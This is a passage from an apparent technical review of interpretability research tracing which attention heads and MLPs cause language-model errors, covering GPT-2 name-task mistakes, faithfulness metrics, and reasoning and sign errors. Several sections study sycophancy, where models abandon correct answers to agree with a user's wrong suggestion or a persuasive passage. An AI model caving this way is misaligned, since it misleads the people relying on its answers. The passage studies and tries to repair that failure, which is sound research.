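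In the third experiment, they tested for mediation by making the same replacement while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, and 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. On those 68 prompts, replacing the object's content corrected the answer only if the S-inhibition heads' outputs could change. On the other 39, the replacement worked with those outputs fixed, so information about the object also reaches the answer by other routes. The 64% of corrections that disappeared doesn't measure the share of the effect that runs through the S-inhibition heads, because an answer changes only when the margin crosses zero.

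The researchers found a second route, through the name movers' keys. Five first-layer heads write at the position of the right name, and later MLPs transform their output. When the researchers copied the name movers' keys at that position from the extended circuit into the original circuit, that circuit gave the wrong name on 35 of the 137 prompts. Copying the keys at other positions never produced the wrong name. The changed keys make ordinary name movers attend less to the right name. They also make negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to, attend to it more. Both changes favour the wrong name. Wang and colleagues set this route aside in their original analysis.

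Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than 137, at least 18 of these errors can arise from either change alone. For those errors, blocking one route might not restore the right name, as in the toy structure where either head is enough.

The first route is good evidence for a cross-layer circuit behind an error, and better than removing heads could provide, because the researchers changed the receivers' inputs and also held the receivers fixed. But the evidence has limits:

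- It comes from one small model from 2019 and one task, on which that model is wrong less than 1% of the time.
- The researchers traced 137 of the 225 errors. Another 56 did not reappear even in the extended circuit.
- The counts come from circuits running with the other heads ablated. Information may take different routes in the intact model.
- The MLPs stayed active throughout, so object information may pass through them on its way to the S-inhibition heads.

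The restored heads also don't seem specific to errors. With resample ablation, adding them raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. They probably contribute to how the model normally processes such sentences, and on a few prompts their contribution is enough to make the answer wrong.

The experiments don't show which property of the object matters, but there is some independent evidence that the choice of object affects GPT-2's answers. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences covering eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the others. Across five versions of the test, the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%.

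These errors aren't quite the same, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and counted anything other than the right name as a failure, even an ordinary word such as "the". That probably explains why the model failed on 20% of the sentences, compared with under 1% when it only had to choose between two names. The strongest correlate of failure they found was a feature for cryptographic keys, but removing it repaired nothing, and accuracy on sentences about "the keys" fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

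### Faithfulness depends on how researchers test it

The 26-head circuit's scores depend on how it is tested. Wang and colleagues reported that it recovered 87% of the right name's lead. They described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. When they ablated the individual connections at the specified token positions, the median score was well above 100%. Using resample ablation, or ablating at every token position, lowered the scores.

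The score can also change greatly depending on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the right name leads by 4 and 0.1 on two prompts in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. Dividing the average leads gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme scores come from prompts where the full model's lead is close to zero, which is also where many errors occur.

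Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In a tiny model built to calculate the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, one connection carries only token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Similarly, the choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit for the name task needs to include whatever indicates that a name comes next.

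This seems right, but it doesn't make every result arbitrary. On the name task, agreement on errors was far below agreement on correct answers with mean, resample and optimal ablation, though the size of the gap varied a lot. A finding that depends on a single method is much less convincing. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that documentation-task circuits tested with values from a changed prompt can fail completely with mean ablation, scoring 0.00 in two models, although a third model's circuit still scored 0.92.

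Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits in the wrong order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) made equal-sized variants of known circuits and compared these scores with how well each variant reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. On the name task, the worse circuit got the higher score in 33.9% of comparisons with mean ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation. This is a little surprising, since mean ablation is usually the gentler method.

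Researchers also choose how much of each selected component to keep. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection from any component that had at least one selected connection. Keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. However researchers calculate it, faithfulness measures what a circuit can do alone. The intact model may not depend on that circuit, because other components can compensate when it is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a separate measure of the damage from removing the circuit.

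### Whether a task has one circuit

Even a faithful circuit may reveal little about a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models. For circuits built from attention heads and whole MLPs, 88.6% of a prompt's circuit, at the median, consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

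But these circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLPs, which may do general work that any task needs. A circuit that matters about equally for addition and science questions is unlikely to explain why a model gets one sum right and another wrong. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more task-specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but their median overlap was only 3.9%.

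The circuit found also depends on the search method. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. One of those methods gave a higher overlap, 0.56, for two *different* tasks. *Beyond Patching* (2026) got more task-specific results by searching for heads that matter for one task and not for others. It found seven for the name task. Six of them, including S-inhibition heads and name movers, belong to the 26-head circuit, so the main parts of the chain traced in the case study don't depend on a single search method.

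Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that a task has no unique circuit. They searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could do the name task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. GPT-2 got every prompt right with either set. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

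Their most extreme example has only three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It gets 86.7% of prompts right. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally work against the right answer. In this circuit, nothing from the prompt reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend about equally to every token. The repeated name then counts twice, so the head lowers that name's logit more than the other name's. If this is how the circuit works, it solves the task in a way that has little to do with the chain of heads in the standard account. A circuit's ability to do the task in isolation is therefore weak evidence that the intact model does it the same way.

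Chen and colleagues conclude that several such mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model. Makou and colleagues found similar variety, but think their circuit search picks different samples from a single redundant mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave circuits that overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. But circuits found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones too, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and their tests detected the difference.

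The two studies use different tasks and ablations, so they could both be right. A difference between two circuits doesn't show that the model works in two different ways. Conversely, Franco and colleagues found that the same heads can receive different signals on different prompts. The wrong-name case may be similar, since most of those errors come from familiar heads receiving an altered signal.

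Error agreement might help to choose between competing circuits, but the two sets of connections that Chen and colleagues compared can't yet be judged this way, because the full model also got all of their test prompts right. The same uncertainty applies to the 63 additions in the case study. A second search that penalised reusing them could show whether other heads bring back the same errors, and whether those errors still run through the S-inhibition heads.

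## Proposed chains behind sycophantic answers, reasoning slips and copied mistakes

GPT-2's wrong-name errors are rare and fairly harmless. Researchers have proposed similar chains of heads for three errors that matter more to users: agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), going wrong during long reasoning, and repeating mistakes from the examples in a prompt. Sycophancy has by far the most evidence, because several groups studied it in 2026 and found overlapping heads.

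### Caving, reader heads and writer heads

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, meaning text that points to an option without offering real evidence for it. The cue could be a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a made-up previous answer presented as the model's own, a true but beside-the-point statement about one of the wrong options, or a worked example that repeats the question with a wrong label. A model *caves* if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued wrong option with it:

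$$\text{caving rate} = \frac{\text{questions on which the model caves}}{\text{questions it answers correctly without the cue}}$$

Models trained as assistants caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue.

To find the heads involved, the researchers ran the cued prompt but replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the uncued prompt. They then checked whether this patch restored the right answer. They call a head a *reader* if its strongest attention from the last token falls most often on the letter of the cued option. A *writer* is a head that restores many right answers when patched but usually attends most strongly to something else.

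So a head can count as a reader without affecting the answer. The attention measure is also ambiguous, because the cued letter appears in the list of options as well as in the cue. A head may attend to "B" because the model is already about to answer "B". Gupta and colleagues checked this on prompts with no cue. In two models, the readers attended most to a given wrong letter on 22–47% of the questions where the model chose it, compared with 4% of those it answered correctly. They therefore treat reader attention as descriptive and base their causal claims on interventions.

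The main intervention patched the top-ranked heads at the same time on questions where the model had given a sycophantic answer. The table shows how often this restored the right answer, with results pooled over the four types of cue.

| Model | Top 8 heads patched | Top 16 heads patched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

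In the first three models, random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. The researchers mostly tested on cases they had not used to choose the heads, but in Llama they had used two in ten of the test cases for both. In Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model, seven heads together restored 80% of the answers that a user's suggestion had changed.

Patching eight heads chosen using three types of cue restored 81–98% of the right answers on the fourth type in Llama and 60–75% in Gemma-2-9B. Patching random heads restored 1–6%. This transfer between cues is hard to explain if each bias has its own mechanism.

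Patching can overstate a head's role, however, because the head's output from the uncued run may already carry the right answer. Inserting it would then supply that answer as well as remove the cue's influence. Mean ablation, which inserts no answer, had much weaker effects. In four of five models, ablating the best single head out of 40 to 50 lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head did. In the fifth, OLMo-2-7B, it lowered caving from 58% to 48% but also reduced accuracy without a cue from 100% to 83%. These ablations covered one head at a time, so they don't show what removing all eight would do.

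### Whether readers feed writers

The names "reader" and "writer" suggest that reader heads detect the cue and pass it to writer heads, which change the answer. Gupta and colleagues tested this only in Gemma-2-2b. They patched three early readers, in layers 13 and 14, on 76 questions where the model had given a sycophantic answer, then repeated the patch while holding three writers, in layers 15 to 17, at their original outputs. As a control, they did the same with three random heads from layers 13 to 18.

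| Heads patched | Right answers restored, writers free to change | Right answers restored, writers held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Three early readers | 17 of 76 | 1 of 76 |
| Three random heads | 10 of 76 | 3 of 76 |

The first row shows that the readers' effect almost disappears when the writers can't respond, but the random heads lost most of their effect too. The writers seem to be a bottleneck for much of what happens in these layers, so mediation through them doesn't single out the readers as the source. Gupta and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

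The comparison may understate how general the bottleneck is. Any random head from layer 18 comes after all three writers, so its effect can't pass through them. But counting restored answers could exaggerate mediation, because a patch that reduces the wrong answer's lead without eliminating it counts as no effect. With one random set and such small counts, the logit margin would have been a better measure.

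The order of the layers is a more basic problem. The experiment left out Gemma-2-2b's main reader, which is in layer 18, after the three writers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three readers are in layers 16, 18 and 20, and the three writers are in layers 15, 15 and 17. The reader comes before the writer in only one of the nine possible pairs, so in the other eight it can't supply the writer with the cue.

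Patching the readers alone also does little in Llama. One experiment used the base model, which has had no assistant training, and put ordinary dialogue or multiple-choice examples before the question to make the model give in. Patching three readers and three writers together restored 53–60% of the right answers, compared with 48–54% for the writers alone and 2–3% for the readers alone.

A test on two stages of training suggests the same thing. In Tulu-3-8B, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, the last stage of training made cues more influential. Gupta and colleagues scaled the readers' attention to the cue at one stage to match the other stage, but this didn't move the cue's influence on the answer towards its level at the other stage. Scaling attention in the six layers below the readers moved it 97–99% of the way. In OLMo-2-7B, scaling at the readers moved it about 40% of the way, and scaling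 in the six layers below them moved it 75–92%.

Scaling in most other layers barely changed the readers' attention, so those layers don't provide a fair comparison. A second experiment avoided this problem by swapping the two stages' complete attention patterns in the same six layers. This moved the cue's influence 61–73% of the way toward its level in the other stage. In each model, none of 20 random sets of six layers moved it by more than 30% in either direction, but those sets excluded the layers containing the readers and the main writer. Much of the relevant processing evidently happens before the readers, although in Tulu the six layers include layer 15, which contains two of the writers.

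At most, the evidence supports the claim that a small group of heads carries much of the effect of several misleading cues, and that the writer heads pass on effects from earlier components. It doesn't establish a dedicated connection from reader heads to writer heads. The same group also doesn't account for most sycophancy outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions, patching the heads restored 15.6% of Gemma-2-2b's right answers, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random heads. In Llama it restored 7.1%, barely more than the best random set.

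### Decision heads and persuasive passages

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what the writers may be doing. The researchers gave four models a passage arguing for a wrong answer, followed by the options. They analysed cases in which the model chose the right answer without the passage and the promoted answer with it, by a clear margin both times.

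In Llama-3-8B, replacing the output of head 24 in layer 17 with its output from the run without the passage raised the right answer's probability by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the next-best head. Sun and colleagues call such heads *decision heads*. The main writer that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B has the same layer and head number, and both groups also identified the same head in OLMo-2-7B.

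A decision head copies the option it attends to. It attends mainly to the line break at the end of an option, which explains why the other study didn't classify these Llama heads as reading the letter. Sun and colleagues patched only the Llama head's attention pattern, not the content at each position, and raised the correct answer's probability by 42 percentage points. The passage therefore changes the answer mostly by changing where this head attends.

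They then looked for what controls that choice. A head's attention score multiplies information at the last token by information at the option, and they approximated it with a single direction for each:

$$\text{score}_j \approx \gamma\,(u_q \cdot x_{\text{last}})\,(u_k \cdot x_j)$$

where $x_{\text{last}}$ is the vector at the last token, $x_j$ is the vector at option $j$, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are the learned directions and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, and the query factor was always positive. Under this approximation, the option with the largest $u_k \cdot x_j$ gets the most attention. Changing the decision head's keys along the corresponding direction to favour a chosen option made the models select it on 56–90% of the factual questions, where a change with no effect would give 25%. Random directions had almost no effect.

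By this account, earlier heads read the passage and write to the positions of the answer options, which changes the decision head's keys. This is K-composition, which also links the two heads in the standard induction circuit. To test the account, Sun and colleagues removed the promoted answer's name from the passage, for example by replacing "Christopher Columbus" with "A person". They chose replacements that led the model to answer correctly, so each pair of passages was nearly identical but only the original misled the model.

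Swapping a single earlier layer's attention output between these two runs, only at the options, could change the answer. A substantial part of this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the swap but held the decision heads' attention patterns at their original values. Copying only the attention patterns produced by the swap into an untouched run reproduced much of the effect. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the earlier layer influences the answer partly by changing where the decision heads attend, and they separate this route from others.

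However, the sender in this test is a whole layer rather than a single head. To identify individual senders, the researchers selected eight earlier heads in each model that attended to the passage and affected the answer when patched. They patched all eight together in both directions. The right answer's probability differs between the two runs, and the percentages show how much of that difference the patching transferred.

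| Model | Misleading outputs inserted into the correct run | Harmless outputs inserted into the misled run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 26% |

In Gemma, removing the eight heads' misleading signal often corrects a wrong answer, but adding that signal alone rarely makes a correct answer wrong, perhaps because other heads must contribute too. This resembles the toy structure in which an error needs two contributions. In Qwen, most of the difference evidently depends on components outside the eight heads.

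When the eight heads were patched, everything after them could respond, and there was no comparison with random heads. This experiment therefore supports a joint effect for the heads, while the evidence for mediation comes from a different experiment on layers. Repeating the eight-head patch with the decision heads' attention held fixed would connect the two results.

### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

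A late head that affects sycophancy may just be a head that outputs answers. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated the two functions with a control. They used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user endorsed a wrong option. For the control, they left out the opinion and swapped the labels of two options. If helium moves from D to B, the correct response changes from D to B, just as a sycophantic one might.

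Both changes involve outputting a different letter, but only one involves an opinion. Chen and colleagues patched the vector at the last token, layer by layer, from the original run into each changed run. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this had almost no effect before layer 17 when the labels were swapped, but it began to restore the original answer around layer 12 when an opinion was added. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the answer does.

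Patching heads individually gave the same division. From layer 17 onwards, heads' effects with and without the opinion had a correlation of 0.85. These *answer retrieval heads* seem to be used for any answer. Before layer 17, the correlation was 0.26, and some heads, which Chen and colleagues call *opinion heads*, mattered only when there was an opinion. Replacing the outputs of the top four opinion heads with those from the run without the opinion reduced sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%.

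Zeroing single opinion heads also raised accuracy with the misleading opinion present, by up to 44 percentage points. No single removal reduced accuracy without an opinion by more than 6 points. In the Mistral and Gemma models tested, the signal was spread over more heads.

The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the model wrote a free-form answer, and eight of ten were the same when the user described the wrong option without using any of its words. None of the ten met both criteria for an induction head.

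Opinion heads may carry a pointer to the option instead of its content. Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one and measured whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had about one-fifth of the effect of moving an answer retrieval head's output. A small effect would be expected if the information makes sense only alongside the original prompt, but a weak head would also have a small effect.

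These experiments make the chain plausible, because the logit lens can't decode the opinion as an answer when it first arrives, so something later has to turn it into one. But patching the opinion heads lets the retrieval heads and everything else change together. The evidence for the proposed connection is therefore the order of the layers and what the heads encode. These experiments don't test it by holding the retrieval heads at their original outputs while patching the opinion heads.

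The three accounts also differ on where the earlier heads write, as the table shows.

| Proposed senders | Where they write | Proposed receivers | Receivers held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | last token | writers | Yes, in one small model |
| Earlier heads that attend to the passage | answer options | decision heads | Attention patterns only, with whole layers as senders |
| Opinion heads | last token | answer retrieval heads | No |

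In Sun and colleagues' approximation, information at the last token can't change which option the decision head selects, yet patching opinion heads at that token repairs most answers. The most likely explanation is that the route depends on the prompt. Sun and colleagues put the persuasive passage before the options, so the vectors at the options can include information from it. If a user gives an opinion after the options, as in one version of Chen and colleagues' prompts, those vectors can't contain it, because heads attend only to earlier tokens. The opinion then has to reach the last token some other way. The approximation is also imperfect, so information at the last token may affect the real head more than the formula allows.

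Which heads matter also depends on the form of pressure. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, only four of the ten strongest early heads stayed the same. Several of the newly important heads encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it. In a similar test by Gupta and colleagues, patching readers and writers reversed 75% of retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama, where the entire effect came from the writers.

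### Correct cues use the same heads

These heads seem to do more than produce mistakes. In the study of persuasion, Sun and colleagues also gave models an ambiguous question and then the evidence needed to answer it. Patching a decision head's output from the run with evidence into the ambiguous run produced the right answer in 45% of cases in Llama, 47% in Gemma and 40% in OLMo. In Llama and Gemma, the head that contributed most to misled answers also contributed most to answers based on good evidence. In Qwen, the decision heads ranked first and third, although patching either alone changed few answers.

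Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama's instruction-tuned version were already in the top ten in the base version. Further training more than doubled the average effect of the top ten (from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 restores the original answer completely) but left the retrieval heads almost unchanged. The opinion heads are more specific than the retrieval heads because they respond to what the user thinks. But every opinion in these experiments was wrong, so we can't tell from the results whether the heads respond differently to a correct one.

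A repair based on such heads could therefore make the model ignore good advice. Gupta and colleagues tested this by weakening attention to the cue in every layer. If the cue tokens get a share $c$ of a head's attention, multiplying their unnormalised weights by $\lambda$ changes that share to

$$c' = \frac{\lambda c}{1 - c + \lambda c}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a cue's share of a head's attention drops from 50% to about 9%. In Gemma-2-2b, this reduced the rate of choosing a wrong suggested option from 84% to 31%. The rate without any cue was 14%, so the change removed 75% of the harm the cue had added. But when the suggestion was correct, accuracy fell from 98% to 67%, a loss of 76% of the cue's benefit. In a smaller test in Llama, reducing attention to the cue removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit.

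Training can also weaken the influence of correct suggestions along with wrong ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to respond the same way with and without a cue. They compared four methods, which match the model's answers, internal vectors, attention patterns or rate of choosing the cued letter. All four made wrong suggestions less effective. But when suggestions came before the options, correct ones lost about as much influence as wrong ones on questions the model couldn't answer unaided.

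The trained models made fewer errors caused by cues, but most of the remaining ones still depended on the same circuit heads. Patching these heads corrected 60–91% of those errors, while patching random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%.

Changes before the circuit seem to account for much of the improvement with the two methods that match internal vectors and attention patterns. Copying trained attention weights into the original model reproduced 49–73% of the improvement when the weights came from either of two blocks of layers before the circuit, but at most 8% when they came from layers after it. This fits a chain in which earlier layers pass the cue to the circuit, but the experiment doesn't hold the circuit fixed, so some of the improvement may bypass it.

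The improvement also depended on where the cue was. All the training cues came before the question. Each of the two methods removed 80–100% of the tendency to follow wrong cues when the cue came first in the test questions, but only 14–28% when it came after the options. A cue after the options can't affect the answer by changing the options' vectors, so the training may have weakened one route and left another intact. Nobody has tested that explanation, but doing so would be a simple way to find out whether sycophancy has one route or two.

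Sun and colleagues tried a narrower repair, a small learned correction to the decision heads' keys. It raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points and left 95–96% of answers unchanged on prompts without persuasion. The same correction applied to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This worked better than suppressing all attention to the cue, but prompts without persuasion can't show whether the model still accepts a persuasive argument for the *right* answer.

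### Reasoning slips

Li and colleagues' study of long puzzles proposes a similar division of roles for reasoning errors. Earlier *processing heads* build up the result of a step, and later *answer-writing heads* express it. The researchers call a processing head *erroneous* if it strengthens a wrong continuation and weakens the right one. For example, the model might lose track of an object after a long series of actions, even though it can follow the same kind of action in a shorter puzzle.

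Right and wrong predictions share far more of their answer-writing heads than of their processing heads. Sycophancy shows much the same pattern, with generic heads near the answer and more specific ones before them. If this holds more widely, a search that starts from the answer and stops at the first important heads will usually find generic heads and miss the cause of the particular error, which will be further back.

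Li and colleagues tested whether removing an erroneous processing head restored the right prediction, and how the removal changed what the answer-writing heads encoded. This early head affects both the later answer-writing heads and the answer, but these tests don't establish whether it affects the answer through those heads.

Suppose removing an early head moves the wrong answer's lead over the right answer from 1 to −1, and the later heads that write the answer also switch to the right one. If the lead still falls to −0.4 when those later heads keep their old output, then 1.4 of the total change of 2 did not pass through them. Their switch would account for only 30% of the repair.

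The researchers also built a method that finds and switches off erroneous processing heads while the model is reasoning, and it improved accuracy across several tasks and models. This makes the individual effects more convincing, because choosing heads during reasoning is harder than choosing them after seeing which ones mattered. Still, switching off a head would help whether it fed the answer-writing heads or competed with them. The evidence supports the claim that particular early heads causally affect reasoning slips and also influence later heads, but it doesn't yet show that they affect the slips through those later heads.

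### Copied mistakes

The clearest connection between heads comes from Ye and colleagues' study of off-by-one sums in Gemma-2 9B, where the prompt deliberately elicits the error. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the model continues with "3+3=7". The 7 appears nowhere in the examples, so the model must have inferred a rule and applied it to a new sum rather than copied the answer.

Ye and colleagues call this *function induction*, by analogy with ordinary induction heads. They describe three groups of heads:

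- *Previous-token heads* attend from each example's answer to the "=" before it.
- *Function induction heads* attend from the new "=" to the answers in the examples and write the "add one" rule there.
- *Consolidation heads*, near the end of the model, help turn the result into the final answer.

The first connection makes sense because, at the "=" in "1+1=", the model has presumably already computed that 2 should come next. A previous-token head can carry this prediction to the position of the 3, where the model can compare it with the answer given. A function induction head can then carry the difference to the new sum.

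Path patching into the values of the strongest function induction head supports this link, a case of V-composition. This is better evidence of a connection between individual heads than any of the sycophancy studies provide, but it covers only one receiving head in detail, and the function induction heads mostly work in parallel with one another.

The function induction heads apply a rule inferred from the examples. Whether that produces a mistake depends on the examples and on what the user wants, so the heads are not an error circuit. Ye and colleagues found that the mechanism behind "3+3=7" also contributes to other tasks, including addition in base 8, where 5+5 is written as 12. A model that starts from the ordinary sum, 10, has to shift it to get the right answer, and the mechanism helps with this.

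False demonstrations could mislead a model in at least two ways. If they pair "tomato" with "sport", the model can copy "sport" for the next vegetable, as the false induction heads described by Halawi and colleagues appear to do. If every example's answer is one too high, repeating the error requires the model to add one to the new answer rather than copy an earlier one. These two processes may share previous-token heads or similar attention patterns, but evidence for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

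Copied mistakes and sycophancy also overlap somewhat. One of the cues Gupta and colleagues used was an earlier copy of the same question with a wrong label. They chose eight heads using only the other three cues, such as a user's suggestion, and patching those heads still reversed 93% of the errors caused by the wrong label in Llama and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. The wrong label and the user's suggestion probably enter the model through different early heads, but they seem to change the answer through many of the same late heads.

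## When no chain is found: absent, distributed or hidden by redundancy

Researchers have candidate pairs of heads to test for sycophancy and copied mistakes, but for some other errors, removing or patching heads one at a time had almost no effect. This null result has three possible explanations. The chain may be *absent* because the error arises some other way, for instance in the MLPs. The work may be *distributed* over so many heads that each one matters very little. Or the chain may be *hidden* because other heads can compensate for the one removed.

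Removing one head at a time can't show whether a chain is absent, distributed or hidden by redundancy, since the effects would be small in all three cases. The table uses a made-up group of eight heads to show what other tests would add. The numbers are changes, in logits, in the wrong answer's lead.

| Reading | Remove one head: lead falls by | Remove all eight: lead falls by | Put one head back: lead rises by | Remove one, hold the others fixed: lead falls by |
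|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden: any one head is enough | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hidden: a backup takes over | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the third row, several heads already supply the misleading information, as in the "either enough" structure. In the fourth, one head supplies it, and a backup head restores 3 of the 4 lost logits only when the first is removed. Holding the other heads at their original outputs reveals the backup but not the duplicate heads, while removing the whole group reveals both.

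### Sign errors and late MLPs

In a long calculation, a model sometimes writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. Qwen-2.5-72B made such an error and gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* traces these errors in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and measured how much higher the model scored the sign it had written than the opposite sign. They chose components using one batch of solutions and tested them mainly on another.

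The wrong sign's lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers ablated 5 to 12 late heads per model at that position, one at a time. They also removed the contributions of selected late MLP layers to the choice of sign, first one at a time and then together. The table gives the average change in the wrong sign's lead, in logits, on determinant errors.

| Model | Strongest single head | Strongest single MLP layer | Selected MLP layers together | Random sets of five MLP layers |
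|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |

The Phi head's figure comes from the first batch, and its effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. No single-head removal flipped a sign. In Qwen, the strongest head had less than 7% of the effect of the selected MLP layers, and zeroing all the attention in layer 77 corrected none of 191 errors. Zero and mean ablation gave consistent results wherever the researchers ran both, so the null result doesn't seem to depend on the replacement value.

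For Llama and Qwen, this is good evidence that none of the tested heads writes the wrong sign on its own. The same measurement detected large effects of MLPs in those models, so it could have detected a large effect of a head. In Mistral and Phi, it detected little effect of either heads or MLPs, so the null result for heads is much weaker evidence there. In Phi, random sets of layers even mattered more than the selected ones.

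Even in Qwen, there could be a chain among earlier heads. Two of its late MLP layers push towards a minus sign whether or not it is correct, which requires no information from earlier heads. But a layer between them normally counters this push when the sign should be plus, and the error occurs when this correction is too weak. To correct only in those cases, the layer needs information about the rest of the calculation, which presumably comes from earlier heads. The study tested only late heads at the final position, so it can't show whether a failure among those earlier heads starts the error.

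The researchers also didn't remove groups of heads in Llama, Phi or Qwen, apart from one layer in Qwen, because the single-head effects were small. But if heads are redundant, removing several together can have a large effect even when removing any one of them does not. Their MLP results show a similar pattern. No single MLP layer in Qwen changed the lead by more than 0.46, but five together changed it by 2.52. They attribute this to redundancy and self-repair, though much of it could be simple addition. The two largest single-layer effects were 0.46 and 0.42, so five layers could contribute up to 2.14 without compensating for one another.

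A result from Phi is a more specific reason for doubt. When the researchers both removed the sign contributions of two MLP layers and zeroed the attention that amplifies the written sign, the wrong sign's lead fell by 6.70 logits. This figure doesn't separate the effects of the two interventions, but it makes a joint test of Phi's heads look worthwhile.

The study tested heads jointly in Gemma, where single heads had noticeable effects on integration errors. Removing all the heads labelled as favouring the wrong sign lowered that sign's lead by 1.64 logits in the first batch, compared with 2.86 for removing the selected MLP layers. In the second batch, the figures were 0.80 and 0.91, so heads and MLPs mattered about equally on the same set of errors. The study instead compares the 0.80 with 1.73, but that MLP figure covers only errors with a lead of at least 2. Since these heads contribute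 nothing directly to the answer, they must work through the MLPs that follow, so "absent" seems wrong for Gemma.

### Locating a component without being able to steer by it

The researchers then tried to change the signs. They took the direction $\hat d$ that separates "−" from "+" in the model's final readout and subtracted it from the output $h$ of selected late MLP layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

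Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the layer's contribution along that direction, and setting $\alpha = 3$ reverses and doubles it. In the second batch, $\alpha = 3$ flipped between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs, depending on the model and task. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 across both batches.

Phi was the hardest model to steer, with a success rate of about 4% on both tasks, although it chose the sign late more consistently than the other four models. The main reason seems to be its large margins. On determinants, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits in Phi, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and about 15 MLP layers supported it. The subtraction lowered this lead by 8 logits on average, which was rarely enough to change the answer. Counting only flipped answers would therefore have given a null result, despite the large change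 in the margin.

So a component may contribute to the error even when steering fails, and successful steering doesn't show that the component is specific to the error. In Llama, the same subtraction broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants but none of 72 correct plus signs. It acts on minus signs in general, and the same layers write both correct and incorrect ones.

### Factual errors and copied falsehoods

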